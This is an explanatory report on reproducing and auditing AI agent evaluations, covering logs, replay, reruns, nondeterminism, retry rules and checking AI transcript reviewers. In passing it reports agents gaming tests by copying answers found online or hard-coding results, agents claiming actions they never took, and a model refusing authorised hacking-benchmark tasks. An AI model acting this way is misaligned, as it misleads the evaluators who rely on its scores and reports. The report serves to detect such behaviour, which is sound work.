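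According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, users of its evaluation software, Inspect, can save a run without a score and grade it later, or try a different grader on the same log. But the log alone may not be enough to regenerate a score. UK AISI's *inspect score* explains that this command normally runs the grading code named in the log and uses the model recorded there. If the grader relies on a model that its provider has withdrawn, the evaluator has to substitute another, and any change in the score may come from the substitute.

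People can also re-grade runs by hand if the harness saved enough evidence. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers checked every run that the automatic grader had failed and changed the result only if the agent had demonstrably done the task, for example when the grader had rejected a correct answer because of its formatting. They relied first on the recorded state of the environment and then on screenshots, and never let the model's own account override them. This kind of review is impossible if the harness saves only the agent's last message, because an agent can report a booking it never made. The corrections could only raise scores, since the reviewers did not look for wrongly passed runs.

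*ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, saves video of the session, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. A language model grades the run from this evidence.

### Replay

Replaying a run requires saving everything that could vary between runs, including model responses, tool results, the time and any random numbers. Developers can then verify that the recorded decisions lead to the recorded outcome, and study a failure without paying for the model again. A replay can't show whether the model would make the same decisions in a new run.

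In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six recorded failures without calling a model and got identical results in 20 repetitions. The model responses were simulated, so this is evidence about the recording software more than about real agents. Chronicle can also replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest live with new code. A developer who has added a safety check to a tool can use this to test whether the check would have stopped the recorded mistake.

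Mixing recorded and live steps makes replay harder. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a list of saved tool responses is not enough if the agent sends a different query. Suppose the record holds the result of a search for a company's revenue, but the modified agent searches for its debt. The harness then needs a rule, such as stopping the run or searching a frozen copy of the data.

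The record may also lack something that nobody thought to save. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the saved code from all 71 failed runs in an old set of 147, using a fresh copy of the environment. The runs were on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. A replay counted as a full match if its printed outputs, database changes, pass-or-fail verdict and number of tests passed all agreed with the original in two separate attempts.

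With the declared settings, including the random seed, 42 of the 71 runs matched. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Many of the mismatches came from logins, because AppWorld chooses each login token's expiry time at random. Only one of the 30 runs with at least two logins matched under the declared settings.

Most of the mismatches made no difference to the outcome. In 25 of the 29, the replay stopped because the text of a login token differed. When Liu and Lu ran the remaining code, 24 of those runs ended with the right database and verdict, and one didn't yield a usable result. In the other four, the printed outputs and the verdict matched but the database didn't. Comparing only scores would have missed these database differences, which included password-reset codes.

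Replays that pass every check can still differ in hidden state. In one run, the agent logged in 20 times. Under the declared settings, the replay produced 20 different tokens, while resetting the generator produced the same token every time. Both replays passed every check. Liu and Lu then added a step that logged out with the latest token and used the first one to change a playlist. This worked in the replay with 20 tokens, but the request failed in the other because logging out had cancelled its only token. Anyone who branches off from a recorded run to test a change therefore needs the hidden state as well as the visible outputs.

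### Rerun

A rerun tests whether the agent can do the task again. It requires the same task, container, scaffold, tools and limits, as well as the same model, which is usually the hardest part to preserve. Most evaluators reach the model through a company's servers and can't keep a copy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) found that some providers swap the model behind a name without notice. Resellers may also serve the model at different levels of numerical precision.

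*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, treats sending the same prompt to a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. Its "exact" mode only reports whether the record includes a fixed environment and a seed for every call, without running anything. Another mode replays the run by executing the recorded command again with the saved responses from the model and tools.

Even an unchanged hosted model can give different answers to the same request, so a different score on a rerun doesn't prove that the original was wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model repeats its output exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

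### What an adequate record contains

The table shows a record for an invented run in which an agent fixed the 29 February crash in the date library described earlier.

| What to save | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task and dataset version | `leap-day-crash`, release 1.3, full set of 200 tasks | Builders correct tasks, and a score on a subset isn't comparable with one on the full set |
| Container image | `sha256:9f2b…` | Identifies the files and packages the agent started with |
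| Scaffold | `repair-loop`, commit `4e7a…`, at most 50 steps | A different prompt or limit can change the score |
| Tool definitions | Full text for `shell`, `edit` and `submit` | The wording affects which tools a model uses |
| Model requests and responses | All 23, exactly as sent and received | Show what information the model had |
| Model name | Requested `model-a`, reported `model-a-2026-10-14` | The same name can refer to different models over time |
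| Sampling settings | Medium reasoning effort, at most 8,000 output tokens, no temperature or seed available | These affect the model's answers |
| Tool results | All 22, complete | Allow a replay and reveal copied answers |
| File changes | A patch to four lines of `calendar.py` | Allows re-scoring |
| Grader version and output | Commit `b81c…`; 3 of 3 failing tests fixed, 212 of 212 others still pass | Separates a change in the grader from a change in the agent |
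| Retries and failed runs | Second attempt; the first lost its connection at step 9, trace kept | Reveals whether someone repeated the run until it passed |
| Date and purpose | 12 November 2026, final test | Distinguishes reported results from practice runs |

The code beginning with `sha256` is a hash, a short string computed from the image's contents. Changing any file in the image gives a different hash. Images also have readable tags such as `latest`, but their owner can move a tag to another image, so the same instructions may fetch different software a year later. A hash identifies the image but doesn't preserve it, so the evaluator should also keep a copy of the image. The evaluator should save the full text of prompts too, because a reader can use a hash to confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recover the text from it.

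Unrecorded retries can change a score a great deal. If an agent passes a task half the time and the harness allows up to two retries after a failure, the chance of a recorded pass is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends marking each log as debugging, development or final test, and keeping the logs of any model that acts as a grader. The labels help to catch evaluators who report the best of several practice runs. The guide doesn't formally cover agents, but notes that its practices apply to many agent evaluations.

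Records often fall short of this standard. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) records the software and dataset versions with each saved run, but reports that its harness doesn't store the prompt word for word, truncates very long tool outputs, and can't yet re-score a stored run automatically. According to UK AISI's *eval logs*, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that produced errors.

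One reason for such limits is storage. Each request to the model usually repeats the conversation so far, so if every step adds one message, a 100-step run sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are new. Storing each message once removes most of this repetition. UK AISI's *Log Files* reports that this, together with better compression, made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

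A better reason to withhold a complete trace is that publishing it can spoil a held-out test, which is why Trashchenkov releases only overall results. On a hacking benchmark, a trace may also teach readers how to carry out an attack. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the model's developer. The evaluator can then keep the full record and publish part of it.

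### Capturing what the model was sent

Besides the task, the scaffold sends the model instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and sometimes stored facts about the user. An evaluator who saves only the task and the scaffold's settings would have to reconstruct the rest, and could get it wrong.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a software package that saves the assembled request. TRACE runs agents in a fixed release of Pi, an open-source scaffold. Pi normally loads any instruction files and add-ons it finds on the machine. TRACE switches this off so that a researcher's own setup can't affect the experiment, and starts every run in a new process with an empty temporary workspace.

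Before each model call, TRACE saves the complete context Pi has assembled. It also saves the request as sent to the provider, which can differ because providers use different formats. The log includes every tool definition, tool call and file change, and both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. The agent can't see the logging software.

Hagar's own experiment shows why the full request is worth saving. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. In some runs, the scaffold inserted a message, hidden from the user, with a one-sentence memory about the user just before the question. When the memory named a right-leaning publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 39 percentage points more often. For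 GPT-6 Luna, the rate rose from 8% to 58%. Someone who had saved only the question, the articles and the answer couldn't have explained the change.

TRACE can't record what happens after the request reaches the provider, and the reported model name is only what the provider chooses to disclose. Researchers can't always capture requests this way in commercial agents, which often give them limited control and visibility.

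### Keeping the records of 21,730 runs

HAL's published traces let outsiders study a large evaluation that few of them could afford to repeat. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each, but some benchmarks were much more expensive than others. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because it expected those runs to cost about $20,000. It published all its logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

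The team used language models to search 1,634 of the transcripts, from three benchmarks, and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. Some runs made the agents look better than they were. In eight cases, an agent had found the official answer online. Other agents had written plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Other problems made agents look worse. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One benchmark told agents not to guess, and some models withheld correct answers because they weren't sure enough. Scores also hid differences between failures. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card gets the same zero as one that declines to book, though a customer would much prefer the second.

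The team discarded a scaffold because its prompt, in the official τ-bench code, contained worked examples from the benchmark. They noticed the leak only after paying for the runs.

### What published results disclose

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents and four are static, meaning that the model answers questions or writes programs without acting in an environment. A single auditor read each paper and its code repository and scored five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed).

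| Field | What it covers | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Prompt, tools, limits and container hash | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling, attempts per task and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
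| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a container hash, so none fully identified the environment its agents worked in. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold and environment field lowers the agent average, but the average would be 0.36 without it. The gap arises because the papers don't report costs and describe versions and failures more vaguely.

This was a small pilot, and the papers don't represent current leaderboards. The auditor also had to score two of the agent benchmarks without the full papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second rater might change two or three scores. Changing three agent scores by half a point would shift the agent average by less than 0.04, so the gap would probably remain.

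A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), found similar omissions. It combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into standard records that show who reported a score, how they ran the test and which details are missing. After grouping the results by model, benchmark and measure, the survey found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing.

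One of those settings is temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Some current models don't accept it, as *Causal Agent Replay* notes, so a missing temperature isn't always an oversight. But this exception barely affects the total, because 95.6% of the results also lacked the maximum output length.

When organisations report conflicting scores for the same model, a reader without the settings can't tell whether they ran different tests or one of them made a mistake. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

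Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that complete disclosure doesn't make a result correct. Their record-checking program would accept a temperature of 999, because it checks only that each field is present and has the right type. A researcher could also document the leaky τ-bench scaffold completely, including its container hash, and get a perfect disclosure score. A rerun wouldn't expose the error, because the agent would get the same leaked examples and would probably do just as well.

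## Why does the same evaluation give different results when run again?

Even with a complete record and an unchanged setup, a rerun rarely gives the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In a simple scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 32.4% in its best. Across the 12 combinations, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Papers often report improvements of two or three points based on one run per agent.

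### Sampling and rounding

The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answer every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 put Feynman's birthplace in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

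The differences come from rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A model's calculations involve huge numbers of additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together, which an evaluator can't control when other people are using the server. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

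Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Evaluators can make this change only on servers they run themselves.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much between runs at temperature zero as at the usual settings. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in the simple scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator who chose it for reproducibility would be measuring a weaker agent.

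### How one early difference changes a run

In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to let programs loop over the pages produced by Django's `Paginator` class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The first run then planned to search for the class, while the second planned to check the Django source code. The first searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory and saw more of the surrounding code. The second run passed, but the first failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file.

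An agent is more sensitive to such differences than a chatbot because everything it does goes into its next prompt. A different search returns different text, which leads to a different next command. For DeepSWE-preview in the simple scaffold, two runs typically diverged at token 5 with the usual temperature and at token 56 with temperature zero. Both points are very early in a run of thousands of tokens.

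### Hosted models that change

A provider can also change a model between runs. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), the name DeepSeek-V3 on Together AI's service referred to newer weights from March 2025, and the company later retired it. *The Moving Target* (2026) found that successive releases in four families of open chat models differed by about 6 to 9 points on average on 200 test items about trustworthiness. These were not agent tasks, so the effect on an agent benchmark could be larger or smaller.

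The quality of a hosted model can change even when the provider doesn't mean to update it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to the status page quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with more requests affected in the last week. Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation. An outside evaluator who ran a benchmark in July and again on 1 September would have had even less information to explain a difference in scores.

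### Memory and time limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The company ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it went over the recommended amount, and the loosest had no cap. The score was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, and the share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

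Preventing crashes explains only part of that gain. Raising resources to three times the recommended amount greatly reduced crashes but produced no detectable change in the score, because most of the agents that crashed had not been close to a solution. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks. The resource limit also affects which model looks better. On one statistics task, some models start by installing several large Python packages. With a tight limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's built-in tools can continue.

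The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times as much memory, the score rose by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic advises being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

When a task has a time limit, the speed of the provider's servers can also change the result, because an agent that waits longer for each response completes fewer steps. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the speed of hosted open models changes over time. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but they did not measure the effect. An agent that times out can still pass, because the grader can check the work it had done by then. In the Terminal-Bench runs that *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analysed, 11.8%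 of the graded timeouts passed.

### Websites and scaffolds

A live website can change between runs, and so can the packages an agent installs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven agent benchmarks into one common scaffold and evaluated 15 models in more than 400,000 runs. For two benchmarks that involve web research, they compared live access with saved copies of the reference pages:

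| Benchmark and model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites blocked automated visitors, and others returned so much advertising that it used up the agent's token budget. The gaps between scores on the live web and on the saved collection don't show how much a score would change from one month to the next, because the saved collection also made the right evidence easier to find. It consisted of the benchmarks' official sources, which the researchers had checked and cleaned. Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the gaps to changes in the web.

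Changing the scaffold moved scores in both directions. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% in the original scaffold to 63.3% in the common one, largely because the common scaffold used structured tool calls instead of a text format that the model often got wrong. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original scaffold but trailed it by 28.7% to 55.7% in the common one. The original figures are published scores rather than fresh runs, so later changes to the hosted models could explain part of these differences. Even so, the results are a reason to treat a run in a new scaffold as a new experiment.

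### Random graders and simulated users

If a language model grades the work, it can give the same output different marks. *AgentLens* (2026), which combines fixed checks with a model's judgement, repeated one setup five times. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and about 60% of the variance came from whether the agent passed the fixed checks. Sixteen of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The agent's work also differed each time, so these results don't isolate the grader's randomness. To measure that, an evaluator would have to grade one set of saved outputs repeatedly.

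Customer-service benchmarks often use a model to play the customer, which adds more randomness. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. The simulated customer always opens with the same message, but the wording of its later replies varies, so the conversation can differ across an agent's 20 attempts at a task.

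### How much variation to expect

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks, the agent attempts each one *k* times, and its chance of passing task *i* is *pᵢ*. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the average score is:

standard error = √(sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*k*) / *n*

If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, each task adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number passed, for a total of 25. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the score is √25 / 100, or 5 percentage points, so about 95% of runs would score between 40% and 60%. Averaging four attempts per task divides the variance by four, which halves the standard error to √6.25 / 100, or 2.5 points.

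Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add nothing to this error, so two agents with the same average can differ in how repeatable their results are. Li and colleagues measured almost the same average for GPT-6 Astra (58.3%) and Kimi-K3 (57.4%), but Astra had mixed results on only 129 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 had them on 408.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A server fault that spoils 30 tasks on the same afternoon breaks this assumption, and the real variation will be larger than the formula predicts. Running the benchmark on several days helps to average out such faults.

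Readers usually want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that rerunning the same ones can't reduce. For example, if an agent always passes the same 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, every rerun gives exactly 50%. But with another 100 tasks from the same source, it might pass 45 or 55.

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 points when they treat the 507 tasks as a sample. The model passed some runs and failed others on only 160 tasks. By the formula above, the standard error from rerunning the same tasks can't be much more than √(160 × 0.25 / 20) / 507, or 0.3 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding tasks would reduce that part.

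To compare two agents, the evaluator should run both on the same tasks and compare their results task by task. Suppose agent A passes 50 of 100 tasks, and agent B passes the same 50 and 6 others. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the agents differed on only six tasks, and B passed all six. If they were equally good, all six differences would favor the same agent only about 3% of the time.

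Pairing removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others, but not the randomness of each agent's own runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed on SWE-bench Verified, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

### Which retries are fair

Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. In the more elaborate of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. It solved only 15.5% all five times, so a harness that counted a task as solved after any pass would also hide how unreliable the agent is.

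As in Trashchenkov's benchmark, a retry is fair only when an infrastructure failure spoiled the first attempt. *Async-RBench* (2026) reruns such attempts with the same settings and counts exactly one valid score for each planned run. *ThunderSync* (2026) also keeps a record of the failed attempts. If a task never becomes available, it reports the evaluation as incomplete instead of dropping the task. Dropping tasks can change the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

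Failed runs are common enough to affect results. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) needed 768 scored runs for eight agents and lost another 341 to provider failures, cancellations and runtime errors. Some agents had more than three valid runs on a task, so the benchmark counted the three most recent, whatever their scores.

If a harness doesn't separate technical faults from the agent's own choices, it can report an outage as bad judgement. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where agents run companies in a simulated supply chain, the harness at first treated a failed call to the model as an order for zero goods and recorded a rule violation. GPT-6 Luna's failures stopped once the harness kept within the account's limit of 20 requests per minute. Seven of DeepSeek's failures occurred because the model used its entire output allowance on hidden reasoning and never placed an order.

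The harder cases are those in which the agent may have caused the fault:

| What happened | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|
| The container failed before the agent started | Run again, with no score for the failed start |
| The provider's service failed during the run | Run again with the same settings and keep the record |
| The agent gave a wrong or unreadable answer | Count the result |
| The agent used up its stated time or token limit | Grade what it left behind |
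| The agent broke its own environment | Count the result |

The last rule comes from *InfraBench* (2026), whose agents repair computer networks and could otherwise get another try by disconnecting themselves. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns tasks that end in an unreadable answer, an empty answer or a hard timeout. This gives unreliable agents extra chances, so its scores aren't comparable with those from a stricter benchmark.

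There is disagreement over whether running out of memory should count as the agent's failure. *Accelerate Bench* counts it as one, which is fair if the memory limit is part of the task. But Anthropic's experiment showed that a strict limit can also stop a container over a momentary spike in memory use. Anthropic therefore recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and stopping the container only at a higher threshold.

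Some actions are unsafe to retry automatically, even after a genuine fault. If the connection drops just after an agent sends a refund, repeating the call may send the refund twice. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) never automatically repeats consequential actions, and reports what share of its planned runs received a score. The evaluator should set the retry rules before seeing any scores and apply them equally to every agent.

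### What a rerun should match

A rerun should produce a score within the range expected from the original runs. If the original score and the rerun each have a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 4 points does not show that either score is wrong. A gap of 10 points is a reason to look for a changed model, memory limit or package.

A ranking should also stay the same if the gaps between agents are large compared with the noise and all the agents run in the same setup as before. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points. That order would probably stay the same in a rerun on the same tasks with 20 attempts per task, but the formula suggests that it could reverse as often as three times in ten with one attempt per task.

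Evaluators can realistically aim for an identical trace only when they control everything that can vary, including the model's server. If a long rerun through a hosted model matches the original word for word, the evaluator should check whether the harness reused saved responses instead of calling the model.

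## Can the saved traces be trusted?

When a rerun gives a different score, the saved trace is often the only evidence of what happened the first time. Even a complete trace can be misleading. The recording software may have logged events incorrectly, a reader may misunderstand the trace, or a person or the agent itself may have altered it.

### Errors that look like ordinary results

Liu found the ungraded airline conversations described earlier during a wider audit of two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench). Using only files that the leaderboards had published, Liu found four kinds of error, each of which had produced a believable number.

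τ-bench calls its grader when the agent hands the customer over to a human or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, so the grader never ran. In 23 of the conversations stored as failures for this reason, the agent had made the database change that the task required.

**Doubled costs.** HAL's logging software often recorded the same model call at two levels of the code, and HAL added both entries to the cost. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One agent that cost $74.99 to run appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98. Because the doubling affected only some runs, it distorted the cost comparison between agents.

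HAL's saved records of an agent's actions can also include the grader's. To find out what the database should look like at the end, the grader carries out the correct steps in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds both the agent's and the grader's steps to a single list, which HAL saved. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence.

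τ²-bench's command for grading old runs with newer code reported scores 59 to 82 points too low for four files of telecom runs. These runs used "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command identifies that mode by one particular agent name, but the files had a slightly different name, so it rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the runs had used. It printed warnings about the failed calls but no error.

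Even a correct fix to a benchmark can change its rankings. τ²-bench announced a fix to the grading of its banking tasks that moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A leaderboard that combines scores from before and after such a fix compares results from two different tests.

Liu proposes a cheap check for each kind of error:

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Missing grades | Report what share of runs the grader actually scored |
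| Doubled costs | Count each model response once, and publish the ratio of the raw total to the corrected one |
| The grader's actions in the record | Label every action with its source: agent, simulated customer or grader |
| Faulty re-scoring | Name the grader version, list every result that changed, and stop if too many replayed calls fail |

Labelling each step with who took it is safer than working that out afterwards. In the first audit, Liu assumed the grader's steps always came at the end of a record, and so misclassified 73 conversations in which they came in the middle.

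HAL's maintainers reproduced the three errors on their leaderboard and published notes about them within five weeks, but they didn't change the archived files. Someone who had already downloaded the traces wouldn't see the notes, so Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors inside the dataset. Two leaderboards can't show how common such errors are. But many other benchmarks also grade a run only when it ends, or replay the correct steps in the agent's environment, so they could have the same problems.

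### What the logs can show

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a benchmark score alone can't support three conclusions people draw from it: that the agent has the skill, that it will be useful at work, and that it is safe to use. An agent can pass by copying, fail because a tool is broken, or finish a task correctly after doing something dangerous, and people can tell which happened only by reading the log.

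They propose four principles for reading logs:

1. **Decide what the analysis has to establish.** Someone looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, should try to miss none, because people can easily check a few false alarms. Someone estimating how much a behaviour changes the score has to limit both misses and false alarms.
2. **Check that the log contains the necessary evidence.** A reviewer can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing the instructions it received.
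3. **Write precise criteria and test them against human judgement.** The test should use logs that played no part in writing the criteria.
4. **Compare the findings with the results.** If cheating occurs almost only in failed runs, it hasn't raised the score much.

They applied these principles to τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs from 13 models. They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. This is much stricter than an ordinary pass rate. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each attempt has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

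Kirgis and colleagues judged half of the tasks flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they dropped these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, though this doesn't mean that the agents' success rate on a single attempt doubled. They say the benchmark understated performance by nearly 50% because the original figure was 48% below the corrected one.

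The two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the dropped tasks. Dropping hard but fair tasks would also have raised the average, so the correction is valid only if these tasks are really flawed. The researchers had started by looking for tasks that agents almost never passed, so they could have dropped some that were merely hard. A separate check by an Amazon team, which they found only after finishing their own, provides some support, since 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged were the same.

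The 40.0% may itself be too high. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on these tasks, and dropping the flawed ones doesn't necessarily remove that unearned credit.

In 13 of the remaining 25 tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in. Their pass^5 scores were similar, so an airline choosing between them on scores alone would miss this difference.

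### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people still need to read the logs because no benchmark designer can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. This is their reply to the objection that all this effort should go into better benchmarks instead. They accept that, in theory, nobody would need to read the logs if the tasks, the isolation and the grader were sound.

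The objection is partly right. Once a log reveals a flaw, the builders should fix the task so that nobody has to keep correcting for it. Reviewers can also find many flaws without logs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated audit of a science benchmark that found 83.3% of the known flaws from the benchmark's own materials, and 91.7% when full agent transcripts were added.

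But some problems come from the model, so a better task or grader wouldn't prevent them. In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts at its private hacking tasks. One model refused to do the task in about 30% of its attempts, often by submitting an apology as its answer. The grader correctly marked these attempts as failures, but they don't show whether the model could have solved the tasks. The pass rate alone wouldn't have revealed the refusals.

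### Checking the AI reviewers

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use language models to search them, as CAISI did when it looked for cheating in its old logs. Another objection is that an unreliable AI reviewer only moves the problem from one model to another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This is plausible, but evaluators still have to test each reviewer.

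Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, explain how to do this:

1. Run the AI reviewer on the logs.
2. Choose a sample that includes passes and failures, clear and doubtful cases, and runs the reviewer did not flag. Without the unflagged runs, the evaluator can't tell how many cases the reviewer missed.
3. Have people label the sample without seeing the reviewer's answers. For questions of judgement, such as whether a response is harmful, several people should label each case.
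4. Compare the two sets of labels, and repeat the test whenever the model behind the reviewer changes.

In one example, the reviewer looked for refusals and agreed almost perfectly with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. Refusals are relatively easy to detect because the agent usually states them openly.

Mohl and colleagues tested reviewers on harder questions. They wrote instructions for finding four kinds of benchmark flaw, froze the wording, and then compared the reviewers' results with human grades on transcripts they hadn't used for development. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

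| Flaw | Share of real cases flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could get the answer without doing the task | 70% | 39% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 16% |

False alarms are a bigger problem when real cases are rare. On the first flaw, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16% of the clean transcripts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve a leaked answer. GPT-5.4 would catch 35 of them, miss 15 and wrongly flag 152 of the 950 clean runs, so only about one flag in five would be right. This still saves work, because a person would have to read 187 transcripts instead of 1,000, but the number of flags would be a very poor estimate of how often agents cheat.

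Many false alarms came from a lack of information about the benchmark's purpose. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software for the agent to install, and GPT-5.4 often reported the resulting difficulties as broken tools. Almost every CVE-Bench run looked suspicious to the reviewers because its hacking tasks require agents to find information they aren't supposed to have.

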